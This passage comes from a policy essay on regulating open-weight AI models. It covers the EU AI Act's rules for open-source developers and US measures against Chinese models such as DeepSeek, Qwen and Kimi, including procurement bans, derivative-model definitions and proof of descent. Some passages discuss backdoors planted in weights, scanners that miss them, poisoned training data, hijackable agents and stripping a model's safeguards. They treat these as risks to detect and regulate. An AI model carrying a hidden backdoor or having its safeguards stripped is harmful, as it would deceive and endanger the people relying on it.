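The requirement to appoint a representative in the EU gives the Commission somebody to contact, but the exemption removes it for most open-source models, including those whose developers are hardest to reach. Where the requirement applies, the representative must resign if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules (*Article 54*). It must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, so the Commission would lose its local contact just as it learned of the problem.

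A foreign developer that only gives its weights away has little reason to worry about exclusion from the EU, especially since Europeans could still download the weights elsewhere. One that also sells hosted access or an app in Europe has more to lose, because the Commission can threaten that business.

A developer can also exclude distribution in the EU in its licence terms. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that, without an explicit exclusion, the original developer stays responsible for a model inside another company's product. If there is one, the guidelines treat the company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. That company would then have to give the authorities documentation about a training process it never saw. The hospital should check the licence for such a clause before choosing a model.

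### How strict the rules should be

Open-source developers have generally wanted the law to regulate how people use AI rather than the components they share. During negotiations on the Act in 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others asked lawmakers to make clear that publishing a component in a public repository would not by itself subject its author to the rules. A volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model has no legal department and can't see who downloads it. If each upload carried a risk of fines, many people would stop publishing, or would publish anonymously and disclose even less.

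This is a good argument against heavy duties for small modifiers, but it doesn't justify letting developers alone decide whether to release the largest models. The Centre for Future Generations, the research group behind *Beyond the binary*, objects in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that no shared standard determines when a model is safe to publish. It wants tiered rules that would require developers to provide stronger evidence of safety before releasing more capable models. National AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds.

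The group suggests letting only vetted researchers download the weights of models above a certain level of risk, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. This could help with research, but a single leak would end the restriction. The group also suggests protecting the specialised datasets needed to adapt a model for, say, biological weapons, because these are often harder to obtain than the model. This looks more durable, since it would still work after the weights had spread.

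The group accepts that open models allow local hosting and independent audits, and it doesn't want to discourage them altogether, but it warns that adopting Chinese ones uncritically would replace one foreign dependency with another. It therefore proposes that EU public bodies direct some of the roughly €2 trillion they spend each year to European developers of open-weight models. Only a small part of that total could go to AI, and the group says models from Mistral, the leading European developer, are 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese models and cost more per token. It opposes requiring public bodies to buy open models where closed ones are much better.

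Public purchasing could still fill a gap in the Act. The group suggests that buyers require European maintenance of open-source components and prefer products with published safety evaluations. A hospital that paid for maintenance could use the contract to make the supplier keep a record of the models its own was derived from, warn the hospital about faults and deliver a corrected version within an agreed time. A French court could enforce that contract against the supplier even if the original developer were in Hangzhou and had no dealings with the hospital.

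## The United States debate over Chinese open-weight models

The US government, like the European Commission, cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded. The US debate has been about whether Americans should trust a model from China in the first place. Moonshot AI made the question urgent in July 2026 with Kimi K3, whose weights it released on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the leading American models.

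An earlier American debate had treated open-weight models as one category, regardless of who made them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks grew.

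### The options after Kimi K3

On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four measures that officials had considered the year before:

- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, an export blacklist.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about Chinese laboratories.
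- The White House could let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- The Commerce Department could write rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all four plans. Some of those officials had since left, and K3 revived the plans. But one of Axios' sources expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban, made up of procurement rules, blacklisting threats and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that others proposed declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving Chinese models.

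On 24 July a large group of companies replied with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but want protections tied to demonstrated harms instead of a prohibition. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and ask lawmakers to deal separately with unlawful copying of closed models.

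Just Security counts 179 original signatories. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon signed later. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to such models. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way. Days earlier, David Sacks had accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. CrowdStrike also signed, although its researchers had found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet.

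The letter never mentions China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out. Its argument is therefore incomplete, because a government could accept everything in the letter and still refuse to run Chinese models. The signatories' best reply would be that most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a ban would leave American companies with weaker ones. American options are improving, though. In October, Reflection released Beam, an American open-weight model with 501 billion parameters.

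### Targeted rules instead of a general ban

The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban, and later events fit that account. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open models from the commercial market nor blacklisted their developers over distillation.

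It had, however, restricted its own purchases. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies can request exceptions, and the order doesn't cover their national security systems. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, notes that the news came days after DeepSeek released a new model. That release can't have prompted the order, which the department dated 24 July but published only in October.

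In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make private companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to comply. The officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Congress was also working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports.

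Two days after the Reuters report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees had questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

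### Two proposals in Congress

U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* already requires the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek, or by the investment firm High Flyer and its affiliates, from its systems. It also bars contractors from using such AI to carry out a defence contract. Section 1651 of the defence bill for 2027, U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would extend this ban to ten more Chinese companies: Baidu, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi.

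Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced H.R. 10670, the China FIREWALL Act, on 1 October, and it would apply to the whole federal government. Zhou reports that the bill would also bar agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model, so an American company could lose its federal customers by building on one. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

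| Measure | Who must comply | Whose models | What else it covers | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | Defense Department and its contractors | DeepSeek, High Flyer and affiliates | Successor models | Waivers for research, security testing, military operations and critical missions | Law |
| Homeland Security order | Civilian agencies | DeepSeek and affiliates | Products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | On request | In force |
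| H.R. 10670 | Federal agencies | "Foreign entities of concern" | Software that relies on a restricted model | Law enforcement, national security, security research | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 | Defense Department and its contractors | The two in section 1532 and ten more | All derivative models | Same waivers as section 1532 | Reported to the Senate 15 June 2026 |

Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. Congress usually finishes the defence act in December, and negotiators from the two chambers can rewrite or drop any section before then. A third bill, from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, would ban models from all "foreign adversary" countries in federal systems. It was also awaiting a vote on 19 October, when the Select Committee on the CCP published *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

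Section 1651 defines a derivative model as one whose "weights, parameters, or training outputs" come "in whole or in material part" from another model. The definition includes models made by fine-tuning, quantisation, distillation, merging or any other adaptation technique. The bill gives no figure for a "material part".

Section 1651 is based on how much of a new model comes from the old one, which is nearly all of it after a light fine-tune. The EU's one-third rule instead depends on how much computing the modifier added, so somebody who lightly fine-tunes Qwen has no duties as a model provider.

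The bill would also change the definition of a "covered artificial intelligence company" to include anyone who produces a derivative of a model from a company based in China. Cursor's maker would qualify because it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The Secretary of Defense would have to issue guidance excluding covered companies' AI where he finds a risk to national security, and contractors would have 90 days to stop using it. Read literally, the bill would also let him exclude other models from Cursor's maker, even those not derived from a Chinese model.

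### Could a contracting officer prove descent?

Suppose a contractor offers an American military hospital a program that summarises patient notes. The contracting officer, who signs the purchase for the government, has to decide whether section 1651 bans the model the program uses. That decision could depend on evidence that only the contractor has.

If the program runs a 4-bit quantised copy of Qwen under another name, the officer needs the program's model file and Alibaba's original weights, which are public, so that an expert can compare them. Thakur and Khoury's method recognised quantised copies easily. The officer doesn't need the exact rebuild that Liu and Tsai recommend, because a few altered weights would not change where the model came from. Evidence is therefore available for an ordinary copy, but it is weaker for a skilfully disguised copy and for the many large Chinese models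 with a mixture-of-experts design, on which nobody has tested Thakur and Khoury's method. If the contractor offers the model only over the internet, the officer has no file to compare.

Comparing weights also works for **an American fine-tune of a Chinese model** if the fine-tuning was light. After heavy further training, as with Code Llama, the comparison is less conclusive. The officer would also have to decide whether the inherited part is "material", which a similarity score doesn't measure. Kimi accounted for a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, and most people would probably call that material, but a contractor could dispute whether a 5% share is.

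A model can also match a DeepSeek model without being derived from it. DeepSeek has published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on R1's answers. Any American fine-tune of the same Llama model would resemble DeepSeek's version, because both started from Meta's weights. To avoid banning the American model by mistake, the officer needs release dates and training records. The contractor should have the training records, and the officer can make the contract conditional on seeing them.

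Comparing weights can't show whether an American model was trained partly on a Chinese model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Tests that compare outputs make too many errors to base a contract decision on. If 50 of 1,000 products were derivatives, the test with a 7.3% error rate would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the others. These figures are optimistic, because a model that learned only part of its behaviour from Qwen would be harder to recognise.

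The developer may not know what is in the training data. A dataset from Hugging Face can contain unlabelled answers generated with Qwen, and web pages now contain text from many models. Proof that a model was partly distilled from another usually exists only if the developer kept careful records, and nobody can prove that no distillation took place.

Section 1652 of the same bill would require contractors to submit a bill of materials before selling the Defense Department anything that uses AI. It would list every model's supplier, origin, lineage and licence, and the origin of its training data. Contractors would also have to be able to supply an updated version within 48 hours of a request. This is close to the record that Liu and Tsai want for quantised files, though the build settings aren't required.

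A bill of materials still relies on the contractor's word, though a company that knowingly lies to win federal money risks heavy penalties under the False Claims Act. An honest contractor who doesn't know the model's full ancestry is in a harder position, because the legislation doesn't specify how to list a lineage that nobody recorded. A cautious company might avoid models of uncertain descent, which would favour large developers that train from scratch.

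### Hosts, buyers, developers and users

The US government can pressure companies that host models, its own suppliers, Chinese developers or American users, but each choice leaves out a different group.

| Pressure on | Example | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Liability for companies that run Chinese models | Customers of American cloud companies | People with their own copies, and users of foreign hosts |
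| Government purchasing | Sections 1532 and 1651, H.R. 10670 | Agencies and their suppliers | Companies that don't sell to the government |
| Developers | The Entity List | Chinese companies that need American goods or customers | Anyone who already has the weights |
| Users | Public disclosure | Companies that know what they run | Companies whose suppliers never told them |

Making hosting companies liable would affect the most people at once, because a few of them handle much of the traffic to open models. But nobody can guarantee that a model has no backdoor, so a host required to give that guarantee would probably drop every Chinese model. Some customers would move to American models. Others might download the weights and lose any filters and monitoring the host had provided. Others might buy access from Moonshot itself, which would send their data to a Chinese company. A narrower rule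 could hold hosts liable for things they control, such as protecting customers' data and serving the exact version they advertise.

Purchasing rules are easier to enforce because the government can refuse to sign a contract. They can also affect software sold outside the government, since a firm that wants federal customers may find it simpler to remove Qwen from its product than to maintain two versions. The current rule for defence contractors applies only to work done under the defence contract, so a civilian hospital with one such contract could go on using Qwen for its other patients.

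Putting a developer on the Entity List seems to do little to stop people using its weights. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 during the July breach, and CAISI, part of the same department that keeps the list, downloaded the model for its tests. Axios' source expected a listing to cut off American access without a licence, but the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

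The US government could block Chinese developers' sales and licensing agreements even if it couldn't block downloads of their models. Sharma says the developers give away the weights and sell the services around them, and compares this approach to Huawei's in telecoms. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

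American laboratories can also make their own models harder to copy. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. If so, the defences might slow the next Chinese models, but they can't affect those already published. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accepts ordinary distillation but objects to the "large-scale, covert" kind. Section 1651 does not make this distinction, so a model distilled with the developer's permission would still count as a derivative.

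Users are the hardest group to police. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports that an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. Requiring disclosure is less burdensome, but it depends on companies knowing what their suppliers use. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, so a customer relying on it could have left Kimi off its own website in good faith. A notice that only names Qwen also wouldn't show whether customers' data stays on the company's own machines, which matters more to most customers.

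### Country of origin as a test of trust

According to CEPA, a policy institute, one camp in Washington wants to designate Chinese models as a national security risk, while the other thinks protectionism would backfire and mainly benefit expensive closed models. Using origin as a test is more reasonable than its critics sometimes allow, because tests of a model's behaviour are so incomplete. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If an auditor can't rule out a backdoor, it makes sense to ask who had the opportunity and the motive to plant one. A developer has the opportunity because it controls its own training data, and Chinese law could supply a motive because it obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

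A clean scan doesn't remove the concern about developers under a hostile state's pressure. Suppose that 1 in 100 of their models has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 from other developers (both figures are invented). If a scanner misses 12% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did in its tests on fixed-sentence backdoors, a clean scan lowers those chances to about 1 in 830 and 1 in 8,300. The models from pressured developers are still ten times as likely to have a backdoor. Nobody knows the real figures, and there is no known backdoor in a widely used model from which to estimate them.

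The committees' comparison with Huawei partly supports their case. Small American carriers bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A company that builds on Alibaba's Qwen models could face similar costs if it had to switch. But telecoms equipment needs updates and support from its maker, whereas Alibaba can't reach a downloaded copy of Qwen on a machine with no internet connection. In that case, the risk comes from what the weights already contain.

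Some of the committees' evidence concerns a different danger, which is that criminals could misuse powerful open-weight models. The committees describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. They also warn that somebody could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars. But criminals can run these models whether or not the American government or Airbnb does, so banning the models from federal offices would not have protected the banks.

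The main objection to the origin test is that it does not identify a specific flaw in a model. Chinese models differ too much for nationality to predict how secure each one is. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were easy to hijack and those built on GLM-5.2 were much harder, yet section 1651 would ban both. A developer on the section's list could not get off the list by passing a test, because waivers depend on the government's intended use of a model rather than its performance.

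An American origin does not show that a model is safe either. Poisoned web pages can also end up in an American developer's training data. If a stranger fine-tuned Llama to halve drug doses, section 1651 would not apply, because Llama is American. The hospital would have to find the fault with the same tests it would use on Qwen.

Another part of the Senate bill, section 1654, would bar the Defense Department from buying certain AI models until they had been tested for biological risks and the Secretary had found their safeguards adequate. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* similarly argues for building up evidence instead of either banning Chinese models or ignoring their risks. Testing takes longer than naming companies to exclude, and current tests miss a lot, so the government could reasonably keep Chinese models out of weapons or intelligence systems in the meantime. For a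 program that drafts summaries on an offline computer, a failed test is a better reason to refuse a model than the country where its developer is based.
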